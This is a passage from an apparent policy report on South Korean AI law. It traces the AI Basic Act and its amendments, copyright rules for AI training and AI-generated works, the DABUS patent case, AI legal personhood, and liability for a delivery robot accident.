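The May 2021 strategy is the best evidence of a link between the roadmap and the Act. It cited the roadmap, adopted four of its tasks and added three ideas that later appeared in the Act: a high-risk category, advance notice and impact assessments. The ministries therefore had these ideas more than three years before the Act passed, and Chang and colleagues say that the Ministry of Science and ICT effectively led the drafting of the Act. But lawmakers could also have taken all three ideas from Europe.

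In the table, "indirect" means that the strategy connects a roadmap task to part of the Act. "Resemblance" means that a task and part of the Act address similar subjects, but no document connects them.

| Subject | Roadmap task | AI Basic Act | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to affected persons | Rights against automated decisions | Articles 3 and 34 | Resemblance; the task itself led to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act |
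| Transparency and labelling | Disclosure standards for algorithms | Article 31 | Resemblance; the strategy added advance notice, but not labels for generated content |
| Companies' own checks | Self-regulation of algorithms | Articles 28 and 30, on voluntary ethics committees and certification | Indirect for certification |
| Safety duties | Technical standards for high-risk AI | Article 32 | Resemblance; the Act's test is computing power, not the field of use |
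| High-impact AI | Technical standards for high-risk AI | Articles 33 and 34 | Indirect |
| Impact assessment | None | Article 35 | None; the idea appears in the strategy |
| Ethics | AI Ethics Standards | Article 27 | Resemblance |
| Fines | None for breaches of general AI duties | Article 43 | None |

The government had already carried out the roadmap's promise of a right to an explanation through data protection law before the AI Basic Act included a similar right. Article 3 of the Act entitles people significantly affected by AI to a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. This right is broader in that it is not limited to fully automated decisions based on personal data, but it is stated as a general principle, without the deadlines and procedures in Article 37-2 of the data protection law.

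The government kept its 2020 aim and general approach on ethics, but the range of issues had grown. Article 27 of the AI Basic Act allows it to publish ethical principles, and in August 2026 it issued national AI Ethics Principles, credited jointly to the relevant ministries (관계부처 합동). The preamble mentions issues such as excessive dependence on AI, fair payment for creative works used in training, false information that threatens democracy, and the burden on the environment and future generations.

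### The Act in operation

To give companies time to adapt, the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect in January 2026. The first year is therefore a test of whether companies will comply without the threat of a fine, much as the government had hoped in its 2020 roadmap.

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. Some changes, including a reorganisation of the presidential AI committee and support for specialists, took effect with the Act in January 2026. The rest took effect on 21 July 2026.

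The amendments mainly expanded government support. They added articles on help with the cost of using AI and on research institutes, but none to the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025, for the original list of articles; Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026, for the amended list).

The July changes also require public bodies to give priority to AI products when buying goods and services. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), an alert on the draft decree, explains that an industry association would confirm which products qualify. The draft also defined the groups that might struggle to use AI and could receive financial help. They included disabled and older people, job seekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small companies outside the capital region.

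More changes may follow. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as reported by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August, seven were before the science and ICT committee and two were at the public notice stage. Several would add duties or protections:

- One would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety.
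- Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are allowed to do.
- A third would require public bodies to review the security of AI systems before using them.
- A fourth would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff.
- A fifth would add children and teenagers to the groups whom the government must protect.

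Other bills would make compliance easier. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. Another would split labelling between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add marks that users can see. Another proposal would state clearly that developers may train AI on non-personal data.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

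Civil society groups wanted the Act to ban some uses of AI outright, as the EU's AI Act does. The South Korean law has no list of banned uses, and it exempts AI used for defence or national security. Chang and colleagues also criticise the narrow high-impact category, the low penalties, and the fact that developers of general-purpose AI don't have to disclose their training data. Civil society groups drafted an alternative law, which an opposition lawmaker submitted to the Assembly as a petition on 3 December 2024, but the Assembly passed the merged bill that month.

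The Act gives people affected by AI some protection. It recognises them as a separate group from users, which the government's earlier proposal did not. They can report violations to the ministry, which can investigate. The high-impact category also covers the assessment of pupils in schools, which the earlier proposal left out. In some cases, people can also challenge a decision under Article 37-2.

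These protections answer only part of the criticism. A report to the ministry may lead to an order against the company, but the Act does not give the person who complained a way to have a harmful decision reversed. An investigation after the fact also cannot replace a ban, which is meant to stop a practice before it hurts anyone. Supporters of the Act can reasonably reply that a ban written too early may also block useful systems, but that argument is weaker for practices most people would find unacceptable in any form.

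Critics on the industry side think the Act already goes too far. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Kim and Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, praise the Act's support for industry but argue that its definition of an AI system is so broad that it could include statistical models in a spreadsheet. They also consider computing power a poor measure of risk, and labels too easy to remove or get around. They expect the rules for high-impact AI to produce a lot of paperwork without showing whether systems work safely.

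The objection to the Act's definition of AI is less serious than it looks. The Act uses the definition of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, which helps companies that operate in several of them. More importantly, the main duties apply only to AI systems that are high-impact, generative or trained with very large amounts of computing power. Even if the definition covers an ordinary spreadsheet model, those duties would not apply unless the model met one of these conditions. The boundaries of the high-impact category matter more than the definition, and companies that are unsure whether a system falls within them can ask the ministry.

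The criticism of using computing power as a threshold is stronger, because a small model used in a hospital could do more harm than a large one used to write advertisements. The Act partly addresses this by regulating high-impact uses separately, whatever the size of the model. A computing threshold is also practical, because a company can estimate before training whether it will cross it.

Kim and Omaar propose replacing much of the paperwork with measurable safety targets for each field and having the government's AI Safety Institute test systems after release. Testing could reveal failures that don't appear in a company's documents. However, tests after release come too late for the first people affected, and investigators would still need records to find out what went wrong, so combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone.

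### Amend existing laws first

By late 2026, the government was more worried about having too many AI laws than too few. In the roughly 29 months from the start of the new Assembly in 2024 to 19 October 2026, 477 bills mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. The monthly rate was about 4.7 times as high. These figures come from the presidential AI strategy committee, as reported by 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. They count every bill that mentions AI, so they overstate the number of proposals to regulate it.

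On 6 November 2026 the committee adopted an AI Legislation Framework to make ministries' policies more consistent. Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another statute can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that statute or its detailed rules instead of proposing a separate law. They should also clarify existing requirements for companies before adding new ones.

The framework allows some exceptions. Ministries will first consider a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. Such a law would fill one of the gaps civil society groups had complained about, though it is too early to know how strict it would be. The committee also left room for separate laws in areas where speed matters for competitiveness, such as AI data centres. If the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights, and existing laws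 are inadequate, the government intends to legislate quickly.

The committee will monitor whether ministries follow the framework. It has less control over members of the National Assembly, who can still introduce their own bills.

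## Copyright, legal personhood and liability, 2021 to 2026

Eight of the roadmap's tasks concerned copyright, inventions and responsibility for what AI systems do. Several would have changed South Korea's most basic laws, including the Civil Act and the Criminal Act. The ministries put off six of the eight until 2023 or later. Only the copyright exception for data mining had a firm deadline, June 2021.

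### Copying works to train AI

To train a language model, a developer collects, stores and cleans large amounts of text, which usually means copying it. Copyright law gives authors control over copying even if no human reads the copies. In the roadmap, the ministries accepted that copying works for analysis without permission is, in principle, an infringement. They promised a text and data mining exception that would define how much copying AI training needs and allow that much without permission.

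Do Jong-hwan, a ruling-party lawmaker and former culture minister, introduced a bill in January 2021 to revise the entire Copyright Act. It included a copyright exception for automated analysis of large amounts of information, including for profit. The developer needed lawful access to the works and could not use them to enjoy the thoughts or feelings they expressed. A company could therefore copy novels to extract patterns of language, but not for its staff to read. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

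The bill resembled Japan's 2018 exception, which also depends on whether someone uses a work for enjoyment. The EU allows data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form, while the United Kingdom limits its exception to non-commercial research. 염 (2026), in *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델*, compares these rules and notes that South Korea still has no explicit exception. 염 also cites scholars who complained that Korean proposals required lawful access without explaining what that meant, leaving it unclear, for example, whether a developer has lawful access to a public web page if the site's terms forbid automated copying.

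Developers therefore have to rely on the Copyright Act's general fair-use clause, Article 35-5, which dates from December 2011. It allows uses that do not conflict with the normal use of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. A court considers the purpose of the use, the type of work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's present or potential market.

On 27 November 2025 the government chose to clarify this clause. A Culture Ministry council of rights holders, developers and experts had decided against a separate exception, according to Asia Business Daily's *Culture Ministry Holds 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2025). The council looked at countries that already had one and concluded that exceptions had not prevented disputes and gave creators too little protection. The same day, the Office for Government Policy Coordination published a deregulation plan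 with 67 tasks, the AI Regulatory Rationalization Roadmap. In it, the government promised fair-use guidelines and a new category of public works that companies could use for training, as Asia Business Daily's *Opening Public Data for AI Training* reported.

The Culture Ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published the fair-use guide on 26 February 2026, about two months late. Under the guide, a news-summary service that takes in whole articles infringes copyright, while some uses for data analysis are exempt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*. The main concern is whether the service replaces the original in the market.

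Suppose a company copies a newspaper's archive to measure how often reporters mention inflation. Few readers would cancel their subscriptions because of the results. If it used the same archive to write summaries that people read instead of the articles, the newspaper could lose customers. The company copies the same amount in both cases, so the outcome would probably depend on the effect on the market.

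The guide helps a company whose case resembles one of its examples, but it does not bind the courts. South Korea's three main broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training AI on their news without permission. A final judgment in such a case would give developers more certainty than the guide, but it might take years.

### "Use first, compensate later"

The presidential AI strategy committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT returned to the idea of a copyright exception for AI training in their 99-task AI Action Plan of February 2026, three months after the Culture Ministry's council had decided against one. They doubted that a guide could remove the risk of lawsuits, and thought copyright law should eventually include an exception.

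The plan treats works differently depending on whether a market for them exists:

- **Works with a market.** For news, books, music and broadcasts, where companies can identify the owner or deal with a collective licensing body, the government will support licensing.
- **Works without a market.** Owners will be able to mark their works as closed to AI training. If they do not, or if nobody can identify the owner, developers with lawful access may use the works first and share revenue later. They must also be open about their training data.
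- **AI in the public interest.** For projects such as the government-backed effort to build South Korean foundation models, the plan calls for a law that lets developers use works in line with the purpose of fair use.

Creators' groups had already rejected an earlier version of the plan, published in December 2025. In a joint statement, they argued that it would weaken creators' control over their works and harm cultural industries in the long run (Park, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose ‘use first, pay later’ stance*). The committee then met both sides on 15 January 2026.

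At that meeting, described in Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*, developers argued that small companies cannot realistically seek permission for every work. They feared that South Korea would fall behind during the dispute, and pointed to Japan's faster progress. Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that anyone would agree to an official formula for compensation. Rights holders wanted developers to consult them first and pay a proper price. The newspaper association's representative called data the private property of copyright holders, and a broadcasting writers' representative said that fair use had become a pretext for taking assets from his vault.

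The developers' argument is strongest for works whose owners nobody can find, because there is no one to ask. Paying later works badly in these cases, though, because the developer still doesn't know whom to pay. The argument is much weaker when a newspaper or publisher is willing to sell a licence. An opt-out also puts the burden on creators, who may not be able to mark copies of their work on other people's websites. Removing a single work's influence from a trained model is difficult, so a creator who objects after training has little bargaining power.

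The proposal for public-interest AI is the hardest to justify. A national model may benefit the public, but the state could buy licences from writers and musicians rather than make them fund the model through lost fees.

염, who works for a subsidiary of the broadcaster MBC, thinks a single payment for training would be too little. A person who buys novels and becomes a writer owes the novelists nothing more, but a model can produce huge amounts of competing text within days. 염 proposes a second payment, similar to a tax, on the commercial use of trained models. The point about scale is reasonable, but 염 accepts that a model's effect on the market is hard to measure, which would make it difficult to set the rate or share out the money fairly.

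The plan gave the Culture Ministry until the third quarter of 2026 to bring a Copyright Act bill to the Assembly. The Ministry of Science and ICT had until the end of the year to propose an amendment to the AI Basic Act, or a special AI law, for public-interest projects. It is unclear whether either bill has reached the Assembly. The AI Legislation Framework of 6 November 2026 makes the special law less likely, because it tells ministries to amend existing laws first.

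Two other legislative steps leave open whether AI developers need permission to copy copyrighted works. A Copyright Act amendment that the Assembly adopted on 10 February 2026 deals with illegal copies and websites that link to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Copyright Act including copyright protection regulation* (2026). A bill of 26 June 2026 on using non-personal data in AI development, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026), could be more relevant, since many copyrighted works contain no personal data. But unless the bill also limits copyright, a developer could have a right to use the data and still need the author's permission to copy it.

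### Works and inventions made by AI

South Korean law reserves authorship and invention for humans. The Copyright Act defines a work as a creation that expresses human thoughts or feelings, and the Patent Act gives the right to a patent to the person who made the invention. In 2020 the ministries worried that if anyone could freely copy what AI produced, companies would invest less in it. They suggested either giving the rights to the people who invested in or developed the system, or recognising the AI as a legal person for intellectual property purposes only. They planned to wait for an international consensus at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency.

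Officials and courts have since continued to require a human creator. In July 2022 the Korea Music Copyright Association stopped paying royalties on songs by EvoM, an AI composer. At the end of 2023 the Korea Copyright Commission registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film made with generative AI, but only as a compilation. Its makers therefore have rights in how they selected and arranged the material, but not in the individual AI-generated images.

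The Culture Ministry and the commission set out this approach in a June 2025 guide to registration. A user who only types a prompt generally cannot register the result, but one who adds to it or arranges it creatively can register that contribution. Registrations of works made with generative AI rose more than tenfold between the first and second halves of 2025. The ministry attributed the increase to the guide, though growing use of AI could explain part of it. Registration does not guarantee that a court would uphold the copyright claim.

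Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. The South Korean patent office asked him to name a human instead. He refused, and the office invalidated the application in September 2022. The Seoul Administrative Court ruled against him in June 2023, and the Seoul High Court dismissed his appeal in May 2024.

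The administrative court read the Patent Act's "person" as a human being, because an inventor acquires the right to a patent and an AI system cannot hold rights. The court also rejected the idea that recognising AI inventors would necessarily help innovation. It feared that humans would innovate less, that a few large companies with powerful AI would collect most of the patents, and that developers could avoid responsibility by blaming the AI.

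The ministries' argument about investment has also weakened since 2020. Companies have invested heavily in generative AI without a general right to own what it produces, because they can charge for access to their systems. Rewarding the output can even cause problems. South Korea's national libraries compensate publishers for the books they must deposit, and people began generating books with AI to collect the money. The Assembly amended the Library Act in May 2026 so that the National Library can refuse such books after a committee has reviewed them, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

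The harder cases now involve people who use AI for part of the work. The 2025 deregulation plan called for the government to draft criteria in the first half of 2026 for judging AI's contribution to an invention and whether a person had contributed enough to claim a design right. The Action Plan also gave the Culture Ministry until June 2026 to clarify the status of content that creators make with AI. Both projects are meant to measure the human contribution, and neither would make an AI system the owner. It is unclear whether these criteria are final.

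### Legal personhood

The ministries were interested in legal personhood for AI mainly because existing law might leave no one to pay compensation or be punished for what an AI system did. The system might cause harm that nobody could trace to a human mistake, or do something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The ministries believed that only "strong AI", meaning AI with human-level intelligence, could bear full responsibility. They regarded current systems as tools, so they saw the immediate task as deciding which humans were responsible for them. They put off even a review of the Civil and Criminal Acts until 2023, although experts in the 2018 survey had ranked personhood as a leading issue.

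The roadmap lists one argument for giving AI legal personhood and one against. Supporters said that legal personhood depends on an entity's economic and social role, so an AI system with an important enough role could qualify. Opponents said that AI is only a tool for helping humans.

The supporters' argument does not depend on strong AI. Companies have been legal persons for centuries without having minds, because personhood makes it easier for them to own assets and make contracts. If personhood depends on an entity's role, South Korea could grant a simple trading program limited personhood today. The better reason for waiting is that suing an AI system is useless to an injured person unless the system has money or insurance, and if the law requires someone to provide the money, the law can make that person liable directly. Personhood could also protect developers from claims they would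 otherwise face, which was one of the Seoul court's concerns.

There is no clear evidence that the Ministry of Justice began its review in 2023, or that the government later proposed personhood for AI. Official steps since the roadmap have moved away from AI personhood. The AI Basic Act places its duties on the companies that develop and provide AI, and the courts in the DABUS case treated AI as incapable of holding rights.

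### Contracts and sanctions

The ministries illustrated the problem with AI contracts using a case from the United States. In 2017 a six-year-old told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that she wanted a toy and some cookies. Alexa treated this as an order, and goods worth about 180,000 won arrived at her home. A contract normally requires each side to express an intention to be bound. If an AI system's decision does not count as its user's intention, the contract may be void, in which case the seller cannot demand payment.

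The roadmap treated an AI system's decision as the user's own, much as the law treats acts of an agent. It borrowed from the rule of apparent agency, under which people can be bound by someone who seemed to have authority to act for them, even without having given it. Suppose a restaurant's AI system orders 100 boxes of tomatoes instead of 10. The seller could enforce the contract if the order looked normal, but probably not if the seller knew it was a mistake.

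This reform may be less necessary than it seems, because the Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions already attributes messages that a computer program sends automatically to the person on whose behalf it sends them. The law remains unclear for systems that choose the goods, the price or the seller themselves. AI agents now make such choices far more often than they did in 2020, so a clear rule would help both buyers and sellers. One of the bills from summer 2026 would require companies to limit what their agents can do, but such a limit would not by itself determine whether a contract that exceeds it is valid.

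The ministries also wanted new sanctions for crimes involving AI, because the nine punishments in the Criminal Act, such as prison and fines, make little sense for software. They suggested that authorities could order an AI system to be dismantled, reprogrammed or disposed of, suspend a service, or cancel the acquisition of property through AI. These administrative measures would not require AI to have legal personhood, since the authority could direct the order at the owner. The Ministry of Science and ICT's power to issue orders under the AI Basic Act partly overlaps with these measures, but applies only to breaches of that Act.

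A related task for 2023 or later was to give legal effect to AI that helps adults under guardianship, such as people with dementia, make and express decisions.

### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Since late 2023, South Korea has allowed delivery robots with a safety certificate on pavements, where traffic law treats them as pedestrians. Businesses that operate them must have insurance. These rules are in the Intelligent Robots Act and the Road Traffic Act, and the government had a separate plan for robot regulation, so the rules do not show that it carried out the roadmap's task on insurance.

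Suppose a certified robot turns suddenly and breaks a woman's wrist. A delivery company operates the robot, a manufacturer built it, and another company supplied its navigation software.

Under the Civil Act, the woman can claim against the delivery company if she proves that it was at fault. Fault would be fairly easy to prove if an employee had ignored a warning that the robot's camera was broken, but much harder if the company had followed every instruction and the software had miscalculated her movement.

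She could also claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act. She would have to show a defect, but not fault. A court can presume a defect if she shows that the robot was in normal use, that the cause lay within the manufacturer's control, and that such an accident does not usually happen without a defect. The manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

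A claim against the software supplier is more doubtful. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, and the ministries noted in 2020 that this might exclude AI software. A court could treat faulty software inside the robot as a defect in the robot, but that would not necessarily make the software supplier liable, especially if the error came from a later download.

The operator's insurance helps the woman if the company is liable but cannot afford to pay. But liability insurance usually does not pay if nobody is legally responsible, so she could still have to pay her own medical bills. The options the ministries considered in 2020 would affect her case in different ways.

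| Option | Effect on the woman's case |
|---|---|
| Specific duties of care for operators and providers | She could point to a clear duty, such as monitoring the robot, but would still have to prove a breach |
| Liability with little or no fault in high-risk fields | If pavement delivery counted as high-risk, she would mainly have to prove that the robot caused the injury |
| Product liability that clearly covers software | She could also claim against the software supplier if its software was defective |
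| Legal personhood | She could sue the robot, but would need it to have assets or insurance |
| Reprogramming or disposal | Other pedestrians might be safer, but she would receive no compensation |
| Wider compulsory insurance | She would be more likely to receive any money owed to her |

Liability without fault, combined with compulsory insurance, would help an injured pedestrian most. The delivery company earns money from the robot and can spread the cost of accidents across its deliveries, while a pedestrian has no control over the risk. Developers could fairly object that this would make new services more expensive, but without it injured pedestrians would bear the cost themselves.

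South Korea already uses a similar approach for self-driving cars. Under an April 2020 amendment, which predates the roadmap, the car owner's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. In the roadmap, the government promised a further review of car insurance and new standards for autonomous ships from 2023. A law promoting autonomous ships took effect in January 2025, but it is unclear whether the government has completed the insurance standards.

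The 2025 deregulation plan includes changes to rules that hinder outdoor delivery robots and updated safety standards. Better standards may prevent some accidents and make it easier to prove that a company was careless. But they would not determine who pays when a company meets them all and the robot still injures someone.
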